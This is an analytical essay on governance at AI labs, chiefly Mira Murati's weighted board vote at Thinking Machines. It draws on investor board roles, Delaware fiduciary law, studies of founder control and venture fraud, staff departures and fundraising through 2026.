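Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI without getting a vote on its board. It became a board observer weeks after Altman's dismissal, but gave up the role in July 2024. Apple dropped its plan to take a similar role (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*). In its letter of withdrawal, Microsoft wrote that it was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer needed to observe. But regulators in America and Europe were examining Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, so the role had also become a liability.

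OpenAI then stopped having board observers and offered its investors and partners regular meetings instead. Microsoft had already influenced OpenAI without a board seat in 2023, when it helped Altman return as chief executive. That is not evidence that it could have removed a chief executive.

In January 2025, the Justice Department and FTC filed a *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*, the agencies argued that board observers can count as directors "in certain circumstances". They also argued that a resignation does not always end a Section 8 claim, because a company might keep using confidential information it had already learned.

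These were arguments to a court, not a ruling, made in the last days of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's choice to lead the FTC, objected to part of the statement, but according to the law firm BCLP, he was objecting to an argument based on a different law. The investigation of Andreessen Horowitz also suggests that the Trump administration is still interested in shared directors.

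### What a director owes and risks

A partner who joins a board takes on duties that can conflict with the fund's interests. The leading case on this problem concerns Trados, a translation software company whose sale in 2005 left common shareholders with nothing. One of them sued the directors, arguing that they should have kept the company going in the hope that his shares would become valuable. In 2013, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that directors should generally favour common shareholders over preferred shareholders when their interests conflict, as long as the company keeps its contractual promises to the preferred shareholders.

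The court found that the Trados directors had not followed a fair process, but they won because they convinced the court that the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale, so nothing was a fair price for them.

A fund without a seat avoids most of this problem because shareholders are usually free to put their own interests first. Larkspur's Series A fund could campaign openly for the $25 million sale, but its director would have to consider whether the founders and employees might do better by waiting.

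Directors rarely have to pay damages themselves. Delaware law lets a company shield them from paying for careless decisions, though not disloyal ones. Companies also normally buy insurance for directors and cover their legal costs. A lawsuit can still take years, and the other side may obtain embarrassing emails, as happened at Good Technology.

A board seat also takes up a partner's time, and a small investor gets little of the benefit from that work. At Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation, the reported minimum investment of $50 million would buy about 0.4 per cent of the company. If a partner's advice raised the lab's value by 1 per cent, or $120 million, a fund that invested the minimum would gain only $500,000. A fund that invested $1 billion would gain $10 million from the same advice.

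Murati's extra votes make a board seat less attractive to investors. An investor director would have the usual duties and lawsuit risk but could not win a vote against her, so a fund might decline a seat it would want on an ordinary board. Founder control could therefore be a reason investors stay off a board, as well as something they accept because they did not want a seat.

### What Google and Amazon have instead

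Google and Amazon, which both sell computing to Anthropic, have invested billions of dollars in it without getting a vote. The New York Times reported in March 2025, based on court filings, that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, could own at most 15 per cent, and had no voting rights, board seats or board observers. Amazon had committed $8 billion, and its securities filings describe the stock it received as non-voting.

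Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in 2023, when Spark led a funding round. Google and Amazon also invested in Anthropic, but they develop competing AI models, so Anthropic had reason to keep them off its board. They also had reason to stay off it, to avoid the attention of regulators. In November 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, so it could not investigate the partnership as a merger. Google would have found it harder to argue that it lacked such influence if it had held a large voting stake and a board seat.

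Large investors can have influence through contracts, without a board seat. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. According to Tech Monitor, the labs had to spend a large part of the money on the investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also received "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" that varied by deal. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) adds that the investors could see sensitive technical and business information that might be unavailable to others.

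Venture funds can get information by contract too. Under NVCA's model agreement, a company regularly sends its larger investors its accounts and a budget, and lets them visit and question its managers. The company can refuse to share this information with a competitor, so an investor that also builds AI, such as Google, may need to negotiate access separately. These rights replace part of what a board seat provides. An investor can see that a lab is running short of cash and decide not to invest again, but cannot vote to change the lab's spending plan.

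### Why the founder still does not need extra votes

None of these reasons explains why Murati can outvote independent directors. If a lab's board had a founder and four independent directors with one vote each, its investors would avoid the duties, the time and the competition-law risk, and the board could still dismiss the founder. Giving the founder a weighted vote removes that protection without relieving investors of any further burden. If anything, investors with nobody of their own on the board should care more about having strong independent directors.

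A chipmaker might care less about how its shares perform if it earned enough from a founder's spending. But Andreessen Horowitz, which led the 2025 round, is a fund and would normally need the shares to do well.

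## The view that investors are making a mistake

Some critics doubt that Murati's investors had good reasons to accept her terms. Nnamdi Okike, who expected weighted board votes to stay rare, also objected to them in principle. He told Garfinkle that this kind of voting "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to govern major corporate decisions.

A board can be useful without ever overruling the chief executive. If she might lose a vote, she has to explain her plans to directors who can reject them, and she has a reason to tell them bad news before they hear it from someone else. A founder with a weighted vote doesn't need her directors' approval, so she can give poor answers to good questions about the lab's research without consequence.

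Other investors were less worried. Greg Sands called the weighted vote "a governance innovation", and Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said there is no general standard for how much power a founder should have. Neither explains what the other directors are for. Those directors could still advise her, and a sensible founder would listen, but the quality of the board's oversight would then depend on the person it is meant to oversee.

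### Why experienced investors might get it wrong

Investors can let admiration for a founder replace checking what she does. The law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen call this "founder worship" in *The Perils of Founder Worship* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They argue that investors may stop asking for the usual board seats and vetoes when a founder has enough prestige and the possible returns are huge. Fan and Nguyen recommend that start-ups avoid novel board structures altogether.

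Fund managers may also have a personal incentive to accept a bad deal, because they mostly invest other people's money and keep about 20 per cent of the profits but bear none of the losses. Suppose a fund's only investment is $100 million in a lab that has a 10 per cent chance of returning $800 million and otherwise fails. The fund should refuse, because the average return is $80 million, less than it invested. But the manager would receive $140 million if the lab succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, so the manager's expected gain is $14 million.

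This incentive is much weaker in a fund that is doing well, because managers usually take their share from the fund's total profit. If the other investments had already made several hundred million dollars, the same bad bet would lower the manager's expected pay by $4 million.

Investing in a famous company can help a fund manager even if the company fails. Managers often raise their next fund before anyone knows how the last one turned out, so they rely on paper gains and well-known names to raise it. If Thinking Machines raised money at the $40 billion valuation it was discussing, a manager who had refused Murati's terms would have to explain missing the gain.

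None of this shows that her investors acted carelessly, and the funds that turned her down were clearly still asking questions.

Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, argues in *Late Stage Venture Is About Late Stage Founders* that founder-led companies earn their extra returns through the founder's decisions, such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram, and that only a founder can make such decisions "legitimately". If so, a board that could overrule the founder might block the decisions investors are paying for. But the examples are decisions that worked, and a firm that competes for founders has an obvious reason to praise their judgement.

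### What FTX's investors missed

The critics' best-known case is the crypto exchange FTX, which had no investor on its board. Its backers were experienced: Fan and Nguyen name Sequoia Capital, the asset manager BlackRock and the private equity firm Thoma Bravo. They say FTX lacked effective board oversight and proper internal compliance, and that investors overlooked this because of Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation.

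Part of that reputation was moral. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and said he wanted to make money to give it away. Fan and Nguyen think this made investors trust him when they should have been checking the company. Even his scruffy appearance helped, because it suggested that he cared only about the mission.

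FTX had in fact used its customers' deposits to support Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

A director appointed by the investors might have asked where the deposits were and who could move them, but Bankman-Fried might have lied to that director, as he did to others. The case is therefore good evidence that famous investors can put large sums into a company with almost no oversight, but weaker evidence that a board seat would have prevented the fraud.

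FTX is also an imperfect comparison with Thinking Machines. FTX's investors had no directors on its board, but Murati's weighted vote does not stop investors from having directors who see the accounts and question her. The exchange also held customers' money from the start, whereas a lab with no customers has mainly its investors' money to lose. Its founder could still mislead them about its research, which outsiders may find harder to check than a bank balance.

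### Whether founder control leads to fraud

One scandal cannot show how often founder control goes wrong. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collects 614 cases in which someone alleged that an American venture-backed start-up founded since 2000, or its founder, had misrepresented something important, such as the company's finances, technology or customers. The cases come from regulators, prosecutors, private lawsuits and news reports. Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85 per cent had a detected case.

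Dyck and colleagues first compared venture-backed companies with others that had recently joined the stock market, where both face similar scrutiny. After adjusting for industry, year, size and growth, they found that the venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely to face a fraud lawsuit covering the first two years after listing. The paper's headline figure of 54 per cent is this gap divided by the average rate for all the companies. The gap was clear only from 2013 onwards, when founder-friendly terms had become common.

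That comparison doesn't directly show who controlled the companies. To study control, Dyck and colleagues followed 78,852 venture-backed start-ups year by year and looked at what predicted the start of a fraud. Like Ewens and Malenko, they counted board seats, which leaves out weighted votes.

| Feature of the start-up | Likelihood of detected fraud |
| --- | --- |
| Founders control the board | 88% higher |
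| Investors own 10 per cent less of the company | 22% higher |
| One more investor | 8.4% higher |
| The share of investors that are not independent venture funds is 10 points larger | 8.4% higher |

Thinking Machines has several of these features. Its 2025 investors bought about 17 per cent of the company, while investors in the average start-up in the study owned 46 per cent. The Thinking Machines investors included chipmakers and a government as well as venture funds. When a company has many investors, each may leave the checking to somebody else, and monitoring then becomes "everyone's job and no one's job", as Dyck and colleagues write in ECGI's *Venture Capital Has a Fraud Problem*.

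An investor might answer that Murati is not the sort of person who commits fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the five governance features they measured had 5.6 times the explanatory power of five facts about the founders, including age, education and experience. But those facts are weak evidence of a founder's honesty, which the investor would be judging.

Founders who win control may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect fraud. A very ambitious founder, for instance, might bargain harder for control and exaggerate more. Dyck and colleagues therefore also compared each company with itself at other times. Founder control still predicted when a fraud would start, so fixed differences in character cannot be the whole explanation. Things that change over time could still explain the link. For example, a founder whose company seems to be doing brilliantly may gain control and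 also have more to hide. Dyck and colleagues say this part of their work shows correlation, not causation.

Researchers can also count only the frauds that somebody discovers. If investors who control a board quietly replace a dishonest founder and never sue, their companies will appear to have less fraud than they do. But if controlling founders are better at hiding fraud, the true difference is larger than the measured one. Among venture-backed companies that had just listed, where fraud is harder to hide, founder control of the board in the previous year was associated with a 42 per cent higher chance of a lawsuit, and dual-class shares with an 80 per cent higher chance. But those companies had all survived long enough to list, so they are not typical start-ups.

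The rise in detected fraud is harder to interpret. Dyck and colleagues report that, among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, the share committing a detected fraud in a given year grew from 0.11 per cent in 2003 to 0.67 per cent in 2021. They doubt that tougher enforcement explains the increase, because fraud rates fell at companies owned by private equity firms. But investors in start-ups have become more willing to sue. *The End of Faking It in Silicon Valley* reports that they used to avoid taking founders to court, partly to protect their reputations, and Dyck said in the article that larger sums had changed "the calculus".

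The best evidence that investors' eagerness matters comes from booms. Dyck and colleagues found that start-ups that raised their first round when valuations in their industry were unusually high were 27 per cent more likely to face fraud allegations later. When they isolated the part of each boom that came from a general flow of money into private funds, the estimated effect rose to 139 per cent. So abundant capital probably leads to more fraud. Founder control could be one reason, but investors rushing to close deals may also check founders less carefully.

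Investors could accept all of this and still say they made no mistake. At the average rates in the study, roughly nine start-ups in 10,000 begin a detected fraud each year when founders control the board, compared with five when they do not. Over ten years the difference adds up to about 0.4 percentage points. Even if every fraud wiped out a $2 billion investment, the expected cost of this added risk would be about $8 million. By comparison, in the earlier example of a lab that might reach $200 billion, raising the chance of success by one percentage point was worth $333 million to the investor.

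These rates may be much too low for a large lab. The average start-up in the study had raised only $3.6 million. Detected fraud was twice as common among companies with first rounds of $50 million to $100 million as among those with first rounds of $5 million to $10 million, although bigger companies also attract more scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that investors may willingly accept some fraud to back bold founders. Broughman and Wansley similarly argue that funds want founders to take more risk.

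### Whether controlling founders build less valuable companies

Most founders who make bad decisions are honest, so fraud accounts for only a small part of the losses that founder control might cause. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, looked at the value of the whole company, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-sciences start-ups from 2005 to 2012. He scored founder control by giving each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats.

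Wasserman reports that each point of founder control reduced a company's valuation by 17.1 to 22.0 per cent. His underlying estimates imply a drop of about 15 to 18 per cent, because the published figures measure how much more a company was worth with one point less. On the lower estimate, a company worth $10 billion with neither kind of founder control would be worth about $7.3 billion with both.

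He illustrates the choice with Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology. Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats, and the board replaced him as chief executive. His successor led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne admitted he could not have created so much value himself, but he made sure to keep control of his next company.

Part of the result may arise because success causes founders to lose control. A start-up that is doing well can attract venture funds, which ask for board seats. About half the companies answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could follow changes within the same company and remove the effect of differences between companies that do not change, such as the quality of the original idea. This does not settle which change came first, and he says he does not assume an answer in his tests.

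His explanation also fits Thinking Machines only in part. He argues that founders protect their control by turning away investors, co-founders and experienced managers who would want a say, which slows their companies' growth. Murati raised $2 billion and recruited a team of well-known researchers without giving up control, so she seems to have avoided that trade-off at the start. His argument that a founder who is good at developing a product may be less good at running a large company could still apply.

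Wasserman found no significant link between control and value at start-ups two years old or younger, but a link appeared from the third year and then grew stronger. His study therefore gives investors little reason to regret leaving Murati in charge in the lab's first year. By Garfinkle's count, though, Thinking Machines turned two in the autumn of 2026, and her extra votes have no reported end date.

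### Evidence from the stock market

Public companies have a longer record of founder control, mostly through dual-class shares. In *The Governance of Dual Class Firms*, the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira studied companies that had listed on American stock markets since 2000, as unequal voting rights became more common. If such shares kept bad chief executives in their jobs, chief executives at dual-class companies should stay longer than those at other companies.

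Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives keep their jobs longer at companies with dual-class shares. In the ten years after listing, chief executives could expect to serve 6.2 years at dual-class companies and 6.5 years elsewhere. For founder chief executives, the difference was about seven weeks. Founders stayed about a year longer than other chief executives at both kinds of company.

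Critics can reply that a founder might leave the job and still keep control, by appointing a successor, becoming chair and holding enough votes to dismiss that successor later. The comparison also starts at the listing, so it leaves out private companies that failed while their founders were in charge. Adams and Ferreira found only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing, which is too few to conclude much about very long periods of control.

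Dual-class shares may even make a change of control easier. A founder who holds her votes in a small block of shares can sell that block to a better manager and keep most of her investment. With ordinary shares, the buyer would need a much larger stake, and the founder could hold out for a higher price. Murati's weighted board vote lacks this advantage, because a director cannot sell a seat the way a shareholder sells shares.

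The evidence is mixed on whether dual-class shares make companies worth more or less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that researchers still cannot tell, mainly because the companies that choose these shares already differ from other companies. In the 1990s many were family or media businesses, whereas recent ones are often technology companies run by their founders.

Even if founder control lowered a company's value, that would not prove that investors had made a mistake. If it makes a company worth 10 per cent less and investors pay 10 per cent less for their shares, the founder bears the cost. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter of 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998. Dual-class shares sold at lower prices relative to earnings but did not later earn unusually low returns, so investors seem to have accounted for the share structure in the price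 they paid.

Investors in a private lab have less help in setting the price than investors in a public company. Thousands of people trade a public company's shares, and those who think the price is too high can sell. At a lab without a product, the most optimistic fund may set the price for everyone, and there are no earnings to compare it with. Unless Murati accepted a lower valuation in return for control, her investors were counting on her control to cost them little.

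### Why control might need an end date

Founder control could be a good deal for investors at first and a bad one later. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that its benefits tend to shrink in the years after a listing, while its costs tend to grow. A founder's special skills may matter less as the business and its market change. If she sells shares but keeps her votes, she also bears less of the loss from her bad decisions.

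A founder may keep control even when everyone else would benefit from her giving it up. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion more without her in charge, and she values being in charge at $2 billion. If she owns 30 per cent of the shares, she should step aside, because she would gain $3 billion. If she has sold most of her shares and owns 10 per cent, she would gain only $1 billion, so she stays.

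Share prices offer some support for the argument. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, who paired 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class companies that listed at about the same time. They compared each company's market value with the value of its assets. On this measure, the dual-class companies were worth about 14 per cent more than the single-class companies at the end of their first year, but less from the seventh year onwards. The early advantage came from companies run by younger founders. The later discount was largest where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the ownership had widened.

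Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict this pattern, but the companies that chose dual-class shares may have differed from the companies they were matched with in ways the matching did not account for. For example, investors might have been too excited about young founders at the listing and corrected themselves later.

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that unequal voting rights expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. Winden (2018) discusses other triggers for expiry, including the founder's death, her departure from the company, a fall in her stake, and poor performance.

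If the founder of a pre-product lab loses her extra votes on a fixed date, that date could fall in the middle of a long research project. Anticipating it, she might favour work with quick results or sell the company while she still could. Ending her extra votes when she leaves her job would cause neither problem.

A founder with several offers might refuse any expiry date on their control, but investors may not push hard for one either. A venture fund usually aims to sell its shares within about ten years, so the fund that negotiates the first round may have sold by the time founder control becomes a problem. It would lose money only if later buyers paid less for shares in a company they could not influence, and studies of dual-class companies have reached conflicting conclusions on whether buyers do this.

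## Whether money, staff or courts can still restrain a controlling founder

If a founder's extra votes have no end date, they last until she agrees to give them up. Garfinkle expects that founders with mediocre results will have to agree when they next raise money, whereas Goodwin warns that the terms will outlast the bargaining power founders used to get them.

Delaware law makes Goodwin's outcome the default. A company changes its charter through a board resolution followed by a shareholder vote, so a founder who controls the board can block any amendment that would reduce her own votes. A new investor who wants Thinking Machines to have an ordinary board therefore needs Murati's consent. The investor can refuse to fund the company unless Murati agrees, but that works only if she needs the money and nobody else will provide it on her terms. Her employees can apply similar pressure by threatening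 to leave, but only a court can overrule her directly.

### Colleagues who left

Meta tested the loyalty of Murati's team within months of the lab's founding. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly offered to buy the lab in 2025, and Murati refused. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the offer at roughly $1 billion. NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Offer* reports that a Meta spokesman denied the company was trying to buy the lab.

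If the offer came after the $2 billion round, investors with an ordinary liquidation preference would have received the whole sale price and still lost half their money. They had little reason to want that sale, so Murati's refusal is a poor test of what happens when she and her investors disagree. The reported price is at the bottom of the range Don Butler guessed a buyer might pay for her team.

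Meta then reportedly approached more than a dozen of the lab's employees with offers of $200 million to $1 billion each. Murati said that nobody had accepted. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch turned down a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputes, but he moved to Meta in October 2025. The lab said he left for personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*.

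The challenge from Barret Zoph, another co-founder and the lab's chief technology officer, was more about control. In January 2026 he and two others met Murati and argued that he should have more power to make decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by The Independent. She asked why he had not been doing his job in recent months, and dismissed him two days later.

The two sides disagree about the reason. The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Murati told an all-hands meeting she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors. She also reportedly criticised his conduct. Zoph says the company never raised either complaint with him and fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, supported his account in a memo to staff, writing that Zoph had told Murati on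 Monday that he was considering leaving and that she had fired him on Wednesday (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct.

These accounts are partly compatible. Simo also said the hiring had been under way for several weeks, so Zoph was probably already talking to OpenAI when he asked for more power. By the Journal's dates, he made that request and warned that he might leave on the same Monday. He may have already had an outside offer to bargain with, and Murati may have decided to dismiss him before he could resign.

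While she was addressing the all-hands meeting, two more researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, announced on the company's Slack that they were quitting. Metz was also a co-founder. OpenAI hired all three men. Two other researchers left the next day, one of them also for OpenAI.

It is unclear whether the board had any part in the dismissal, since a chief executive can often fire a senior manager alone. At a company with an ordinary board, a chief technology officer who lost an argument with the chief executive could take his case to the directors, who might overrule or even replace her. If Murati's reported terms were in force, her directors could advise her to compromise but not force her to. Her colleagues could still leave, and they did so during a meeting.

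By April 2026, The Next Web had counted nine departures from the founding group. Five people had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. Those who left included Joshua Gross, who had built Tinker, the lab's only product at the time. Murati appointed Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, as chief technology officer. John Schulman stayed as chief scientist.

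Some of the nine may have left for reasons other than how Murati ran the lab. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Shares in a young lab are also riskier than Meta shares, which employees can sell at once. The researcher also mentioned frustration about the lack of a clear product direction, but said the lab had recently resolved it. Kahn and Goldman add that new labs may struggle to get enough chips for their researchers.

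Those who left later changed employers again. CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reports that Tulloch resigned from Meta within a year of joining. By then, Zoph had moved to Google and Metz to Meta. Because researchers change employers this often, a departure is an unreliable sign of what they think of a founder.

### How departures can strengthen a founder's votes

Founders have a reason to listen to their staff because the company loses value when staff leave. But departures may also increase a founder's formal control. In the earlier hypothetical example, Murati owned 15 per cent of the company and her founding colleagues owned 25 per cent, so together her colleagues could outvote her.

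If colleagues who own 15 of those 25 percentage points resigned, and their shares dropped from 100 votes each to one as a result, Murati's portion of the shareholder votes would rise from 37 per cent to 58 per cent. She would gain a majority because the people most willing to challenge her had left. Founders' contracts often let the company take back shares that a departing founder has not yet earned through service, which would have a similar effect.

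The terms on which Zoph, Metz and Tulloch held their shares are not public, so this may not have happened. The possibility still shows a weakness in relying on staff to restrain a founder. Researchers have the most influence when they threaten to leave together but would rather stay, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Once they leave, they can no longer bargain, and their replacements join knowing that the founder is in control.

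### What Murati chose to build

The lab kept releasing products after the departures. In June 2026 Murati previewed what the lab calls interaction models, and the following month it released Inkling, the first AI model of its own. According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the lab admitted that it was not the best available. The lab designed Inkling for companies to adapt with their own data. Inkling is also open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without going through Thinking Machines.

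A fund might question Thinking Machines' decision to let customers download Inkling for free, because they can then use it indefinitely without paying the lab. The lab earns money when customers pay to adapt a model on Tinker, so it is betting that free models will bring in enough paying customers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the lab may not release its later models the same way.

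It did so again in November, when it announced Inkling 2 Small. According to the Chinese technology report *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026), the new model scored 31 on a broad index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 13 for the previous small version. That would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model developed outside China, though the leading Chinese one scored 46. In one of the lab's demonstrations, Inkling 2 Small adapted another company's model by itself in a little over four hours for $426.

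There is no public sign that investors opposed any of this, so it is not evidence that Murati used her votes to impose a plan. In 2025 investors were paying for a team and an idea, but they can now judge the lab by Tinker's revenue and by how its models compare with its rivals'. Garfinkle's prediction depends on investors deciding that the results are mediocre, and they may not agree. A lab that leads the open-weight field outside China but trails the best Chinese models could look promising to one fund and disappointing to another.

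### Whether new investors made her earn control again

Murati has been trying to raise more money since at least November 2025, when The Information reported that her nine-month-old lab wanted up to $5 billion. A second source told the site that the lab was aiming for a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. The January departures came two months later.

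| When | Amount | Reported valuation | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | About $2 billion | $10 billion before the investment | The round closed |
| November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | At least $50 billion | No sign that it closed |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Nvidia invested |
| September 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion before the investment | In talks |
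| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion before the investment | Still in talks |

The departures may explain why the lab failed to close a round at $50 billion, though investors might have rejected that valuation anyway. The Information reported that the departures had "rattled" some of the lab's investors, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Kahn and Goldman's source suspected that OpenAI had timed its hiring to disrupt the fundraising. The $50 billion target was attributed to one source, and in April The Next Web still gave the lab's valuation as $12 billion.

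In the meantime, Murati had money from Nvidia, a supplier that had invested in her company. The companies would not say how much Nvidia invested, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), so it is hard to tell how long she could have operated without a full funding round.

Reports of the September talks are also uncertain. The Information first reported a raise of at least $1 billion and later revised this to $5–6 billion. Dina explains that the new details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing investors in its own funds, rather than from the lab. On 6 November, 孙 cited a Business Insider report that Accel was still in talks to lead a $5 billion round. The round does not appear to have closed by early December.

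The reported figures for a new round cover the amount, the price and the likely investors but not Murati's board vote, so nobody can yet say whether she kept her control. If the lab has issued no new preferred stock apart from whatever Nvidia bought, the 2025 terms probably still apply, because she would have had to agree to any change.

Investors who respond to bad news only by paying a lower price do little to loosen the founder's hold on the company. If the company raised $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion before the investment, existing shareholders would give up 9.1 per cent of it. At $40 billion, they would give up 11.1 per cent. The difference of two percentage points is worth about $900 million at the lower price, which is a real loss to the founding team, but it barely changes the team's voting power if its shares carry 100 votes each.

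The likely investors may also be reluctant to fight Murati over control. Accel and Nvidia already accepted her terms when they invested in 2025. A round at $40 billion would more than triple the paper value of the shares that they and Andreessen Horowitz bought that year, and a public dispute with her could ruin that value. Garfinkle's test would be harder for Murati if she needed a new investor who had no existing shares to protect.

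But she will probably need a great deal of money, because the lab has committed to at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. By Jensen Huang's estimate of the cost per gigawatt, even $6 billion would cover only about a tenth of this, although the lab might rent the equipment and pay over several years. A company that needs this much has to keep raising money, so it cannot ignore investors after one round.

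The timing of funding rounds matters as much as their number. A lab that has $2 billion and spends $100 million a month has enough cash for 20 months. If the founder looks for money after eight months, she still has a year's cash and can turn down an investor who demands an ordinary board. If she waits until month 17, she has three months left, and the same demand is much harder to refuse. A careful founder will therefore raise money early, and each round will restrain her only if the plan goes wrong.

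### Founders who resigned although they had the votes

Adam Neumann, WeWork's co-founder and chief executive, held shares that originally carried 20 votes each, enough to choose the directors and replace any who turned against him. He still resigned as chief executive in September 2019. His votes had already been cut to ten per share, and he agreed to cut them further, to three.

WeWork lost about $900 million in the first half of 2019 and was relying on a stock-market listing to pay its bills. It had also arranged a $6 billion loan that it could draw only if the listing raised at least $3 billion. Public investors balked when they saw its accounts and the control terms of its founder, Adam Neumann, so WeWork stood to lose about $9 billion of expected funding. Neumann controlled the shareholder vote, but the company still needed the money. In October, SoftBank, its largest outside investor,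 rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion, down from $47 billion in January, and took control from him.

SoftBank offered Neumann money as well as pressing him to leave. Under the rescue deal, he could sell SoftBank nearly $1 billion of his shares and was due a $185 million consulting fee. SoftBank later backed out of the share purchase, and they settled the resulting lawsuit in 2021. The deal resembles the payments to founders in Aghion and Bolton's theory, except that Neumann was bargaining over a company that might soon have been worth nothing.

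*Ousted* (2024), by Yifat Aran and Elizabeth Pollman, examines departures like this, in which founders lost the top job despite having the formal power to resist. Travis Kalanick's departure from Uber is another example. In June 2017, after months of scandals, five large investors demanded that he resign, and he did so within a day. The investors reportedly held about 40 per cent of the votes, too few to remove him by themselves, and Uber still had billions of dollars in cash.

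Kalanick's case suggests that a founder can give way before the company runs out of money. Founders in his position also have to consider whether staff, customers and future investors will deal with a company whose owners are fighting in public. Most of their wealth is usually in the company's shares, so they may decide to leave if they think the shares will be worth more without them.

These resignations show that pressure can work, but they can't show how often it fails, because founders who ignored their investors and stayed attract less attention. The resignations also came late. WeWork's investors tolerated Neumann's control through years of heavy losses, and most of the company's value had gone by the time he left. Thinking Machines was in far less trouble in early 2026. It had lost important people, but it had raised $2 billion the previous summer and soon received money from Nvidia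 as well.

### What a Delaware court would and would not overrule

Courts can restrain a founder, but only over certain kinds of decision. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges normally leave a business decision alone if the directors made it honestly, on adequate information and without a personal stake in the outcome. If a founder spent $1.5 billion on a research programme that failed, an investor who had warned against it would almost certainly lose in court. The rule would probably also protect a founder who turned down a good offer for the company because she sincerely believed it was worth more.

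Courts are stricter when a controlling shareholder makes a deal with her own company, or gains something from a deal that the other shareholders do not. She may then have to prove that the process and the price were fair, a test called entire fairness. Neumann had such deals with WeWork, which rented space in buildings he partly owned and paid a company he controlled $5.9 million in shares for the right to use the word "We". He returned the payment after public criticism.

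A judge can assess a deal like that fairly easily, because rents and trademarks have market prices and a founder on both sides of the deal has an obvious motive to cheat. A decision to spend another year on an unproven way of training AI models has no market price. To review it, a judge would have to decide whether the founder was wrong about the science, and if courts did that regularly, directors might avoid risky research altogether.

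A 2024 Delaware case about the retailer Sears Hometown shows that courts may defer to a controlling shareholder on one decision and hold him liable for another. The controlling shareholder, Eddie Lampert, thought a plan by independent directors to liquidate part of the business would destroy value, so he changed the bylaws and removed two of them. The court accepted this because he had acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But it found his later buyout of the other shareholders unfair and awarded them about $18 million.

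In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which made it harder to challenge a controlling shareholder's deals in court. Previously, to avoid the fairness test, a controlling shareholder generally needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the unconnected shareholders. Now either one is enough for most deals, but buying out the other shareholders still requires both. The law also protects controlling shareholders, in that role, from paying damages for carelessness. They remain liable for disloyalty and bad faith.

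Suppose a lab's founder owns a data-centre business and wants the lab to buy it for $300 million. She might once have needed the investors' votes as shareholders to protect the deal from a lawsuit. Under the new law she can rely instead on a committee of directors who have no stake in the deal, provided the committee can reject it and acts in good faith and without gross negligence. She could not sit on the committee, but with a majority of the board's votes she could choose its members. An investor could still challenge those directors' independence from her in court.

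Senate Bill 21's definition of a controlling shareholder also accounts for weighted votes. A person qualifies by controlling most of the shareholder votes, or by having the right to choose directors who cast most of the board's votes. Someone who runs the company can also qualify with as little as a third of the shareholder votes. In the hypothetical case where Murati had 37 per cent, she would probably qualify. If she did not, she would still owe the company a director's duties.

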